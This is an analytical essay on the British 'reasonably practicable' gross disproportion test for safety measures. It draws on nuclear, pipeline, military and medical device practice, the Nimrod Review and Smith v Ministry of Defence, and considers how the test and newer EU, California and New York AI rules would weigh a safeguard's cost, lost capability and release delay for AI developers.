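Only the duty-holder's own costs count, but the benefits extend to everyone the measure protects. Under the 2004 draft, benefits can also include avoided spending on emergency services, evacuation and decontamination. HSE's principles also include avoiding the food bans and land-use restrictions that would follow an accident. So if an explosion would stop nearby farmers from selling their milk, preventing that loss counts in favour of a safety measure, but if the measure leaves the same farmers without fertiliser for a month, their resulting loss does not count against it.

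If an attacker uses an AI model to disable a hospital's computers, the harm to patients counts, and the disproportion factor multiplies it. But if the hospital has to wait three months for a model that would have saved its doctors time, that loss does not count.

The rationale for the rule is that the law places the duty on whoever creates the risk, so the test is what that person would have to give up. Part of the customers' loss is counted indirectly, because the company loses the price they would have paid. The rule leaves out whatever the product was worth to them above that price. This may be very little for an ordinary chemical with several suppliers, since customers can buy it elsewhere. It could be a great deal for an AI service that people use free or for a few pounds a month, particularly if no rival offers anything as good.

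The nuclear sector has spelled the rule out most fully. If a safety measure at one site would spare a neighbouring site an expense, ONR does not let the first operator count that expense in its own case unless the same company owns both sites. ONR also considers it has no authority to weigh national aims such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". In the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), officials, regulators and the industry agreed that only the risk and sacrifice of the duty-holder's own business are relevant to the duty.

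A different rule applies to the environmental effects of the same power stations. Operators must use the "best available techniques" to limit them, and the UK government says this test does allow for wider social and economic factors. Parliament could write a similar allowance into a law on AI, but would have to do so expressly.

The public's interest can also affect what a regulator does about a breach. The UK government separates whether a company has complied from what happens next, and a regulator may let a project continue even though the company has not fully complied. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, complained that nuclear regulators and operators have no incentive to maximise social benefits. In March 2026, in *Building our nuclear nation*, ministers promised to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth. This would widen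 ONR's discretion but would not by itself make the public's loss part of an operator's sacrifice.

The danger that a safety measure itself creates is one kind of public loss that may already count. In its withdrawn note on hazardous installations, HSE told inspectors to subtract any added risk to other people from the benefit of a measure, as far as the duty-holder controls that risk. If a company stores a chemical in drums instead of a large tank, for example, its neighbours are safer but the workers who handle the drums are in more danger. Kletz (2004), in *Looking Beyond ALARP*, describes a risk that moved off site. After the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, the manufacturer adopted a safer process, but the new raw material was made elsewhere, and making it was just as hazardous.

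A developer would gain a lot if this argument succeeded, because the deaths a safeguard causes would be subtracted from the lives it saves before the result is multiplied. The pipeline industry's current guide values preventing a fatality at about £2.5 million, which is HSE's 2001 figure as adjusted for inflation by UKOPA. With a factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to £25 million on a safeguard expected to save one life. If the developer shows that the safeguard is also expected to cause one death, because patients lose a medical tool, the net benefit is zero and the developer doesn't have to spend anything. If the same death were counted as a cost instead, it would add only £2.5 million to the cost of the safeguard.

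The argument applies better to a tool that a hospital already relies on than to a new model. Delaying a new model prolongs the risk patients already face but adds no new risk, because they never had the model.

### The size of the disproportion factor

With a factor of 10, the limit in HSE's chemical plant example was about £82,000 over the plant's remaining 25 years. Lost production can easily exceed that. If the plant makes £10 million a year in profit, it earns £82,000 in three days, so a measure that needs a special four-day shutdown would exceed the limit even if the equipment were free. If the company can fit the same equipment during its annual maintenance, it loses no extra production and has to go ahead.

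The £82,000 limit is approximate. In the 2004 draft, HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used cautious figures, exceeding the limit by less than that factor is not compelling evidence that a measure is unreasonable, so a measure costing £200,000 might still be required. Estimates of how often an AI model would contribute to a serious attack could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, in which case a developer could rule out very few safeguards by calculation alone. Similarly, under HSE's withdrawn note, inspectors were to apply the precautionary principle where there was good reason to think that serious harm might occur and the evidence was too uncertain to rule a measure out with confidence.

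Discounting has a modest effect in the same direction. HSE discounts future costs at 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits at only 1.5%, because it expects people to value safety more as they grow richer. This raises the largest continuing production loss that the plant's owner would have to accept from £3,280 a year to about £4,100. The effect would be negligible for an AI model that stays on sale for a year or two.

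The usual disproportion factors go back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast. At the inquiry, John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested figures that ONR still cites.

| Source | Situation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B inquiry | Risks to workers | Up to 3 |
| Sizewell B inquiry | Low risks to the public | About 2 |
| Sizewell B inquiry | Higher risks to the public | About 10 |
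| HSE, withdrawn note | Close to broadly acceptable | At least 1, possibly 2 |
| HSE, withdrawn note | At the tolerability limit | At least 10 |
| UKOPA, 2026 guide | British pipelines | 10, unless a company has its own figure |
| Irish energy regulator | Petroleum and gas | At least 2, with strong justification below 10 |

UKOPA's guide illustrates the factor with invented figures. On a suburban pipeline, extra patrols cost £2,700 a year and reduce expected casualties by 0.000264 a year. This works out at £10.23 million for each death prevented, 4.1 times the official value, so the operator needs to take further measures. On a rural pipeline, protective concrete slabs cost 10.1 times the official value for each death prevented. UKOPA calls that borderline and tells the operator to recheck its assumptions. Replacing the pipe with a thicker one costs 24.9 times the official value, so the operator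 need not do it.

A temporary diversion around the works costs £250,000, a quarter of the cost of the thicker pipe. The operator pays to keep the gas flowing and counts that payment as a cost instead of the lost supply. A developer could similarly keep its previous model in service while it works on a safeguard for the new one. The cost of the delay would then be the cost of running the old model, plus whatever the company loses because the old model is worse.

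In comments on the draft from UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, one member called the choice of factor subjective and predicted disputes over it. The member also thought £82,000 trivial, because it would not pay for significant protection on most buildings. If an accident that kills 20 people already gets a factor of 10, the scale has no higher factor for a disaster like the gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands.

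The last criticism matters most for AI, because some developers and researchers worry about accidents far larger than Bhopal. The benefit side grows with the number of deaths, but each death counts the same as in a small accident. At the draft's value, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million people represents £12.5 million of expected harm a year, so a factor of 10 would require spending up to £125 million a year to remove it. HSE has sometimes weighted large accidents more heavily. According to the same comments, one of its indices for major-hazard sites raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.4, which would make a million deaths count as about 250 million. A regulator that used this weighting for AI would find very few safeguards too expensive, so the decision whether to use it could matter more than any argument about lost output.

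### Australia and the United States

Unlike Britain, Australia writes the gross disproportion test into its statutes. Under the model work safety law that most Australian states and territories have adopted, a duty-holder must first assess the risk and the available ways of reducing it, and only then consider cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The national rail safety law has the same structure. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, counts a measure's effect on productivity as a cost, consistent with HSE's rule on continuing losses. A developer under such a law could cite the loss from a slower or weaker service as a cost, but could not set a launch date first and then consider only the safeguards that fit before it.

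The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with delay more explicitly. To impose a new requirement on an existing plant, beyond what adequate protection demands, it must normally show that the extra safety justifies the cost. Its rule lists the cost of "facility downtime" and of "construction delay" among the things to consider. Lost output counts for more than it does in Britain because the Commission has to make the case and applies no disproportion factor. The Commission does not weigh cost when a requirement is necessary for adequate protection.

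When a reactor stops, the Commission's analysts count the cost of replacement electricity rather than the losses homes and factories would suffer in a blackout, because other power stations make up the shortfall. The same approach is sensible for AI, since people who cannot use a new system for three months will mostly use an older one or a rival's. They lose only the difference in value between the new system and the substitute. A developer that counts the full value of its new model as the loss is assuming that its customers have no substitute.

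### The economists' objection

In *ALARP — What does it really mean?* (2011), the economist Michael Jones-Lee and the risk researcher Terje Aven considered how gross disproportion conflicts with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a measure is justified if its benefits exceed its costs. The official value of preventing a fatality already reflects what people would pay for their own safety, so multiplying it by 10 makes companies spend more on safety than people seem to want. The suburban pipeline patrols cost £10.23 million for each death prevented. The same money could prevent four deaths elsewhere at £2.5 million each.

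HSE tells its new staff that the legal test is not a simple balancing of costs against benefits. This describes the law accurately but does not address economists' doubts about whether the law is sensible.

A better reply is that the company takes the profit while other people bear the risk. The official value comes from what people would pay to reduce a risk to themselves, but a plant's neighbours might reasonably ask for more before accepting a risk that someone else profits from. And the money a company saves by leaving out a safety measure may go to shareholders instead of preventing four deaths elsewhere.

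Another reply is that the estimates are uncertain. In a note it has since withdrawn, HSE said that a factor of 2 may not differ significantly from 1 given the errors in the estimates. A margin for error makes sense, but a company that has already used cautious estimates may allow for the same error twice. The UK government warns the nuclear industry about safety margins accumulating this way.

For AI, the objection is stronger in one respect, because the effects of the disproportion factor and the rule on whose costs count multiply. Suppose that for every £1 a developer loses through a safeguard, its users lose £9. With a factor of 10, the developer must accept a loss of up to 10 times the harm prevented. Its users can then lose up to 90 times the harm, which brings the total to 100 times. Counting the users' losses would reduce that maximum to 10 times the harm, and so would cutting the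 factor to 1 while still ignoring the users. Doing both would reduce it to 1, which is ordinary cost-benefit analysis and leaves no margin if the harm has been underestimated.

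## Military safety rules that count lost capability as a cost

HSE lets a company count the profit it loses through a safety measure, but doesn't address lost capability as such. The UK Ministry of Defence applies the reasonably practicable test to its ships, aircraft and vehicles, and for years it told its staff to count lost military capability as a cost.

Defence Standard 00-56 sets safety requirements for the Ministry of Defence's contractors. Under the 2007 issue, the cost in the gross disproportion test "includes the loss of defence capability". The Ministry's *SMP07* (2007), a procedure for the teams that buy equipment, gives the standard's definition in full.

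The standard no longer contains the phrase. The current issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), uses HSE's definition, which weighs a risk against "the trouble, time and money needed to control it". The ministry's newest department-wide policy, *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026), describes the cost as money, time and effort.

Guidance for buyers still counts lost capability as a cost. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* (2021) opens with the newer, shorter definition but later says that cost includes "penalties to military capability". An earlier leaflet from Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the Ministry's procurement body, *ALARP in a Military Equipment Capability Context* (2013), treated the loss of equipment as part of "time and trouble". On that reading, the newer definition still covers lost capability. An AI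 developer could therefore cite the Ministry's practice, but not the current text of its standard, and neither would bind a court.

### The decision procedure

The 2013 leaflet contains a flowchart for deciding whether to keep using equipment with a known risk. Suppose an armoured vehicle's brakes overheat on long descents.

The duty-holder first asks whether the risk can be made tolerable and ALARP without restricting what the vehicle does. Staff look for a design change, such as better brakes, and then a procedural change, such as stopping to let the brakes cool.

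If that isn't enough, the duty-holder asks whether the risk would be tolerable and ALARP with a capability restriction. For example, the army might still use the vehicle but limit its load or keep it out of the mountains.

If neither answer is yes, the army stops using the vehicle for that activity unless exceptional circumstances apply. If they do, it may continue only while they last, and it must start looking for safety improvements. DE&S defines exceptional circumstances as those where failing to carry out an activity is a greater risk to safety or national security "than ceasing the activity". Both halves of that comparison describe stopping, so DE&S presumably meant "continuing". The 2026 policy is narrower for risks in the unacceptable region, listing only actual or imminent combat and saving a life.

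If the answer at either of the first two stages is yes, the only remaining check is whether the risk will stay ALARP without further work. If it won't, the duty-holder sets an action and a due date.

The first two questions are harder to separate than they appear in the flowchart, because a restriction is itself a safety measure. If the army rarely drives in mountains, keeping the vehicle out of them sacrifices little capability, so the restriction is reasonably practicable and the risk was not ALARP without it. The duty-holder therefore has to estimate the lost capability before answering the first question.

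An AI developer that followed this procedure would have to consider a partial release, such as a model that cannot run code, before choosing between full release and none.

### Going ahead before the fix is ready

Lost capability also affects when a duty-holder can declare a risk ALARP. DE&S's leaflet allows this before every safety measure is in place if the armed forces need the equipment in the meantime, but not if money is the only cost.

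In the leaflet's example, a system has an unacceptable risk. A modification would make the risk broadly acceptable but would take a long time to design and test. A quicker interim control would reduce the risk to the tolerable region. The duty-holder may keep using the system with the interim control, provided the modification follows as soon as reasonably practicable.

DE&S requires a fully costed programme for the permanent fix, and missing the programme's deadlines, particularly for lack of money, invalidates the ALARP status. The operational need must be closely defined, and the duty-holder must say which uses it excludes, such as non-operational ones. If the need changes, the duty-holder must make the case again.

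An AI company might want to release a model with a simple filter while it builds a better one. To meet similar conditions, it would have to limit the early release to users who could not wait, such as an electricity network's security team looking for flaws before attackers find them. It would also need a funded plan and a date for the better filter. If it missed the date because it had moved the engineers to another product, it could no longer justify the early release.

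### The Ministry's worked example

DE&S shows the arithmetic in a set of training slides, DE&S's *Journey to ALARP*. An accident would kill two people, and the chance of it is 1 in 1,000 each year. The equipment has 20 years of service left, and DE&S values preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit of preventing the accident is then

0.001 × 2 × £2 million = £4,000 a year, or £80,000 over 20 years.

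DE&S multiplies this by a disproportion factor that rises with the class of risk, from 1 for broadly acceptable risks to 10 for unacceptable ones. The factor is 6 in class B, the upper part of the tolerable region, so the limit becomes £24,000 a year, or £480,000 in total.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 2021 procedure still suggests valuing a death at about £1 million, which would halve both totals. DE&S also does not discount future benefits, and at HSE's rate of 1.5% a year the £80,000 would fall to about £69,000. But if the same two people were exposed all year, each would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, which is HSE's tolerability limit for workers. That would be a reason to use a factor of 10, which would raise the limit to £800,000.

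The slides quote the old definition, which includes loss of defence capability, but the example leaves that loss out. Suppose a modification costs £380,000 and takes the equipment out of service for three months. If only the money counts, the Ministry has to pay for it, because £380,000 is below the £480,000 limit. If three months without the equipment is worth more than £100,000, the total exceeds the limit and the Ministry may leave the modification out. The decision then depends on a value that has no market price, and the people who supply that value may be the ones who want to keep the equipment running.

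The Ministry's 2021 procedure includes another method for factors that are hard to price. Staff weight each factor, score every option against it and choose the option with the highest total. This avoids inventing a price for lost capability, but the scoring has no disproportion factor, so any preference for safety has to come from the weights, which are also a matter of judgement.

### Why the benefit of flying comes second

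Military aviation has its own rule on risks to life, the Ministry of Defence's *Regulatory Article (RA) 1210*, which reached its tenth issue in June 2026. Under the ninth issue (September 2025), a duty-holder makes two separate judgements. The duty-holder first decides whether the risk is ALARP, and only then weighs the residual risk against the expected benefit of the flight to decide whether the risk is tolerable.

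The Ministry's stated reason for the order is that nobody can fully understand the residual risk until they have applied the ALARP principle. The order also makes it harder to count the same benefit twice, an advantage not mentioned in the rule.

Suppose a rescue squadron flies 200 missions a year, each worth £20,000, for a total of £4 million. A safety part costs £100,000, and fitting it would cancel ten missions worth £200,000 in total, so its full cost is £300,000. The part should prevent £60,000 of harm, which is multiplied by a factor of 6 to give £360,000. This exceeds the full cost, so the squadron has to fit the part. If the squadron counted the whole £4 million as a cost, it could refuse this part and almost any other, then use the same £4 million again to argue that the larger remaining risk was worth taking. Keeping the two decisions separate prevents this, because only the ten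 cancelled missions count when deciding whether to fit the part, and the other 190 count when deciding whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

The second step can also rule out a flight that has passed the first. A risk that is tolerable for an urgent mission may be too high for a less urgent one, even if nobody can reduce it further. Similarly, a developer might have done everything reasonable to stop criminals using a voice-cloning feature for fraud, but if customers mostly use the feature for birthday greetings, the remaining fraud could still be too much to accept.

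Other military rules separate the steps less carefully. The Ministry's 2021 procedure for buyers describes ALARP as the lowest practicable risk "bearing in mind the benefits flowing from the acceptance of the Risk", which brings the benefit of the activity into the first step. Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) does so openly. Its *Safety Risk Management Process* states that the significance of an activity has "a direct bearing on the reasonably practicable judgement", and allows staff to consider whether the organisation is a commercial manufacturer or a military operator preparing for deployment. A developer would prefer the Australian approach because it could cite a model's importance when arguing against each safeguard.

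### Whose capability is lost

When the Ministry grounds a helicopter, the Ministry itself loses the use of it. Counting that loss is consistent with the civil rule that only the duty-holder's own costs count. DE&S's slides likewise define the sacrifice as what the duty-holder incurs. A company that holds back an AI model it meant to sell, however, loses only the profit, while its users lose the rest of the value.

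The Ministry differs from a developer because it exists to provide defence and makes no profit by taking the risk. A developer might still argue, with some justification, that defence is a public service, so the Ministry is counting a loss to the public. The closest parallel in AI is a public body that runs its own system. A health service that switched off a diagnostic tool could count the loss of some of its capability to treat patients, while the company that sold the tool could count only lost sales. The same safeguard might then be reasonably practicable for the company but not for the health service, an awkward result that follows from putting the duty on organisations with different purposes.

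The analogy also applies to models that a developer uses internally. If a safeguard slows the model that writes the developer's own code, the developer bears the whole loss, though HSE's rule on lost productivity already covers that case.

The people at risk are different too. Soldiers and aircrew are trained, and they work for the organisation that exposes them to the danger. DE&S says the tolerability criteria may be stricter for other employees of the Ministry, and stricter still for the general public. The victims of an attack carried out with an AI model would mostly be members of the public.

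In DE&S's procedure, a senior duty-holder within the armed forces leads the decision to use the Ministry's exception for national security. Some AI developers make an argument that sounds like this exception, that a delay would let a rival country get ahead. Under the 2023 standard, however, only accountable persons can judge whether a risk is ALARP and tolerable, and a contractor's role is to supply evidence. In military aviation, the most serious risks go to the most senior duty-holders, and the Defence Secretary must be told of any risk that might cause wider public concern before anyone accepts it.

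A company that supplies the Ministry also keeps its own legal duties. Part 2 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) says that a contractor's obligations under the 1974 Act may conflict with "the operational imperative", and that the contract should deal with this. Part 1 adds that contractors cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution. An AI company that left out a safeguard because the Ministry was in a hurry might therefore have to defend that choice as its own.

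### The Nimrod Review

The main worry about counting lost capability as a cost is that an organisation under pressure will judge its equipment indispensable and its risks acceptable. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, shows how badly an organisation can misjudge its own risks. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review (2009). He later told a nuclear industry conference that fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe and that enemy action played no part (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

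The Ministry already had a safety case for the Nimrod, a structured argument, with evidence, that the aircraft was safe to use. According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years to produce, cost more than £400,000 and missed the main dangers. The Nimrod Review blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

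The Review also criticised the Ministry for letting budget cuts and business targets distract it from airworthiness. Its main criticisms were of complacency and cost-cutting, so they do not establish that lost capability should never count. But they suggest that weighing lost capability against risk is of little use if the people doing it have already decided that the equipment is safe. A developer could make the same mistake by pointing to earlier models that caused no disaster, because that record would cover a few years at most and the earlier models would have been less capable.

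The Ministry's current rules provide some protection against this. Aviation duty-holders must record why they rejected a measure as grossly disproportionate, and the military aviation regulator inspects those records. A developer that claimed lost capability as a cost could keep similar records and show them to an outside inspector.

### Smith v Ministry of Defence

In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered whether the Ministry's decisions about equipment could be challenged in court. Roadside bombs in Iraq had killed Private Phillip Hewett in 2005 and Private Lee Ellis in 2006, both in lightly armoured Snatch Land Rovers. Their families argued that the Ministry should have provided better protection. Other claims arose from a 2003 incident in which one British tank mistakenly fired on another, and those claimants said the Ministry should have provided better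 training and supplied equipment for recognising friendly vehicles.

The Ministry asked the court to dismiss the claims without a trial, relying partly on combat immunity, which protects the armed forces from negligence claims over what they do in battle. The court let the claims go ahead by four votes to three. Lord Hope, for the majority, said that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly and did not extend to planning and preparation before the fighting. On the separate claims under the right to life, he thought that high-level political decisions about procurement and decisions made in contact with the enemy would usually be beyond the courts' reach. Between those extremes, a court would have to look at the facts and take care not to impose "unrealistic or disproportionate" obligations. Lord Mance, dissenting, feared that the ruling would lead to "the judicialisation of war".

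The case was about negligence and human rights, so the court did not apply the gross disproportion test or decide how much weight to give lost capability. The Ministry settled the Snatch claims in 2017, so they did not produce a ruling on that weight either. The Defence Secretary apologised to Hewett's mother for delays in bringing in safer vehicles.

*Smith* still makes it harder to use urgency as an excuse. The Ministry may have to justify equipment choices it made before a battle, so an AI company is unlikely to persuade a court that competition exempts its own choices from review. The company has no combat immunity, and it usually decides which safeguards to build months before a launch.

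## AI laws, medical device rules and proposals to apply the test to AI

In Britain, an AI developer is most likely to owe a "reasonably practicable" duty under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Under that section, every employer must run its business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside its workforce to risks to their health or safety.

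The duty covers only health and safety. A model that helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers puts patients' health at risk, but one that helps someone empty a bank account usually creates no such risk. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), which concerned bacteria in a museum's cooling system, the Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possibility of danger was enough.

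The risk must also come from the way the developer conducts its "undertaking", or business. HSE treats this as a question of fact and gives great weight to whether the duty-holder can control the conditions of work and the place where the activity happens. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off users. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, it gives up most of that control, although the decision to publish was its own. A developer that trains and runs its models abroad could also argue that its undertaking lies outside the Act.

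Even if section 3 applies, HSE may not enforce it. HSE gives consumer safety low priority and does not ordinarily investigate consumer goods where consumer protection law provides an adequate penalty. It also cites a 1975 letter in which a minister said that its parent body was not responsible for the safety of products sold to the public. HSE makes exceptions where the risk is high or justice requires action, and it can issue a notice prohibiting an activity if the danger is serious and imminent and the responsible authority cannot act in time. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice would probably fall outside HSE's priorities, but HSE might act if one were about to help someone poison a water supply.

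HSE's statement on AI is mainly about employers who use AI. They must assess any use that affects health and safety at work, including cyber security threats, and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. If a refinery uses a model to adjust its valves, the refinery's operator has this duty. When judging what is reasonably practicable, the operator can count what it would lose by choosing a safer but less capable model, even if the developer would lose nothing.

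HSE also regulates the design and supply of machinery and equipment for workplaces. This remit clearly covers a factory robot that runs an AI model, but less clearly a chatbot subscription. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27, and says it wants to reach a point where AI risk is no longer novel.

Newer rules in Europe and the United States differ on whether money, lost performance or delay can excuse a missing safeguard.

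| Rule | Money | Lost performance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| British reasonably practicable test | Yes, if grossly disproportionate | Probably, as lost profit | Yes, as lost profit or interest |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | No | In part | No |
| EU code of practice | Not if the risk is unacceptable | Not if the risk is unacceptable | Not if the risk is unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, unless the developer promised the safeguard | Same | Same |
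| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much as in California | Same | Same |
| EU medical device law | No | Yes, if the balance of benefit and risk gets worse | No |

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The provider must eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, tell users what they need to know, and make sure the residual risk is acceptable.

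Technical feasibility depends on what engineers can do. If a second model could check every ambulance decision for £2 million a year, the provider could not leave it out because of the expense, though it might under the British test. A court could still relax this requirement by applying the EU's general principle of proportionality. The Act also leaves some room for judgement, because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design or information, and the provider has to judge what residual risk is acceptable.

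Providers have a stronger argument when a safeguard reduces performance. A high-risk system must also be accurate enough for its purpose, and Article 9 requires providers to seek an appropriate balance between the Act's requirements. If a safeguard made the ambulance system miss more heart attacks, the provider could argue that the safeguard met one requirement by breaking another. The provider would find it much harder to object to a safeguard that only made the system less attractive to buyers.

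A provider cannot sell the system before it meets the requirements, even if meeting them delays the launch. The Act lets a national authority allow temporary use before the formal assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. The authority, rather than the company that wants to sell the system, decides whether waiting would do too much harm.

None of these duties binds providers yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight categories of stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for others. The regulation left the risk management duties unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues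 that the EU only bought itself time. Legislators responded to complaints about cost by giving companies a later deadline, but they added no new grounds for leaving out a safeguard.

### The European code for general-purpose models

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control over the model. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

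The code's safety and security chapter requires a company to set criteria for acceptable risk and to proceed only if each systemic risk, and the overall risk, meets them. Otherwise the company must add safeguards or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. The code lists refusals and staged access for vetted users among the possible safeguards, so its drafters expected companies to accept some loss of capability and some delay.

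Under these rules, a company cannot use cost to justify an unacceptable risk, much as it cannot use cost to justify a risk above HSE's tolerability limit. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and may consider cost when it does. If it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster because a stricter limit would delay its next model, concern about delay has influenced the result before testing begins.

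The code has some protection against this. Companies must justify their criteria and explain in a report to the AI Office why they went ahead. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in testing, for safeguards that fail and for abilities that improve after the assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' frameworks often leave this margin out.

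The code also lets a company stop looking for further reasonable measures once a risk is acceptable with the margin included. The British test would still require it to adopt a cheap safeguard. The code is therefore stricter than the British test about high risks but may require less when the risk is low.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, including the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

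The Act does not require any particular safeguard or set a maximum level of risk. A developer can decide that a filter would cost too much, make the model worse or delay its release, and leave it out of the framework. A developer that has promised a filter must keep the promise or change the framework and publish its reasons, which could discourage cautious developers from promising much.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". American courts usually judge what is unreasonable by weighing risks against burdens, as they do with product designs. A developer could therefore probably have cited expense, lost usefulness and perhaps delay, but it would have had to defend its conclusion that the risk was reasonable.

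Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 neither state had a general rule against releasing a model with an unreasonable risk.

### Medical devices

EU medical device law comes closest to making lost capability the only accepted reason not to reduce a risk further. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as reducing them without worsening the ratio of benefit to risk.

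Suppose a tool reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show a tumour. It finds 90 of the tumours and wrongly sends 300 healthy people for a biopsy. If adding a second model would cut the false alarms to 200 without missing any more tumours, the manufacturer has to add it, even if it would double the running costs. The manufacturer could instead make the tool more cautious about reporting a tumour, which would also cut the false alarms to 200, but the tool would then find only 70 tumours. If missing 20 more tumours is worse than doing 100 unnecessary biopsies, the manufacturer should not make this change.

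The regulation does not expressly exclude financial considerations. The earlier directives used the same phrase, and for those directives the European edition of the main risk management standard for medical devices, EN ISO 14971 (2012), did exclude them. It stated that ALARP includes an economic element and that manufacturers should not apply it on economic grounds.

The device rule is almost the reverse of HSE's approach, which lets a company count its own financial costs but not what its customers lose. Under the device rule, a manufacturer counts what patients lose and leaves out its own costs. The device rule also has no disproportion factor, so a safeguard that does slightly more harm than good fails the test.

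The rule does little for a company that wants to launch early, because the ratio covers only effects on patients who use the device and leaves out those still waiting for it. As under the AI Act, a national authority can allow a device onto the market before its assessment is finished if patients need it.

A similar rule would suit an AI system that advises patients, because the people who benefit from it are mostly the people it might harm. It would suit a general-purpose model less well. If a filter that stops the model from helping a poisoner also hampers chemistry students, the students lose and the poisoner's possible victims gain. A ratio designed for one group of patients does not determine how much the students' loss should count, so Parliament or a regulator would have to decide.

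### The Commission's challenge to the British test

The British test once nearly lost its allowance for the cost of safety measures. A 1989 EU directive required employers to "ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to the ...". Member states could make exceptions for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, and for exceptional events whose consequences nobody could have avoided even with all due care, but the directive had no general exception for measures that cost too much.

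In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007), the European Commission argued that it was unlawful to qualify employers' duty to their workers with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". It said an employer was responsible for any harm to workers' health unless one of the directive's narrow exceptions applied. The British government replied that the directive did not make employers liable without fault.

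The Court of Justice agreed with Britain on that point and dismissed the case. The directive imposed a general duty of safety but did not require any particular form of liability. The Commission had also failed to explain clearly enough what the duty required, or how the British wording failed to meet it.

The court therefore never decided whether weighing safety against money was compatible with the directive. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, also rejected liability without fault, but his reading gave employers less room to argue that a precaution was too expensive. He thought they had to prevent or reduce foreseeable risks as far as possible, given technical progress. The directive's preamble supports this reading, since it states that safety should not be subordinate to "purely economic considerations".

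The directive no longer binds Britain, but the case is still a warning for AI developers in the EU. The AI Act's phrase "technically feasible" is close to Mengozzi's reading. A developer arguing for a gross disproportion test under Article 9 could not cite the judgment as approving that test, because the Commission lost on narrower grounds.

### Proposals that count the cost of a safeguard

Researchers have proposed applying ALARP to AI since at least 2022. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) analysed Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI was selling access to. They rated each danger by its severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4, and its likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They gave a rating of 1E to the danger that a malicious group would use Codex to help build a weapons system. This was improbable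 only because Codex could not yet handle anything beyond small, tightly specified tasks, and they warned that the risk might grow as the model advanced.

They recommended ALARP for choosing among safeguards, which they described as balancing safety benefits against "the actual costs to implement". That phrase covers engineers' time and computing, but does not clearly include customers' losses. They did not mention gross disproportion.

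The paper was stricter about limits on how often customers could use Codex. It said developers should use them until they were highly confident that they had dealt with all the potential hazards, even if this held back harmless applications. It also suggested adding short delays between the model's answers so that programmers would check its code. The paper therefore acknowledged lost usefulness and delay but did not treat them as good reasons to drop a safeguard while the risk was poorly understood.

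*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses ALARP as part of the safety case, the kind of structured argument that the Ministry of Defence produced for the Nimrod. In its example, a developer cannot remove all the dangerous knowledge from a model's training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to discourage harmful answers, then trains it to reason about safety rules before answering. At each stage, the person responsible for the risk decides whether to accept the remaining risk or use more resources to reduce it.

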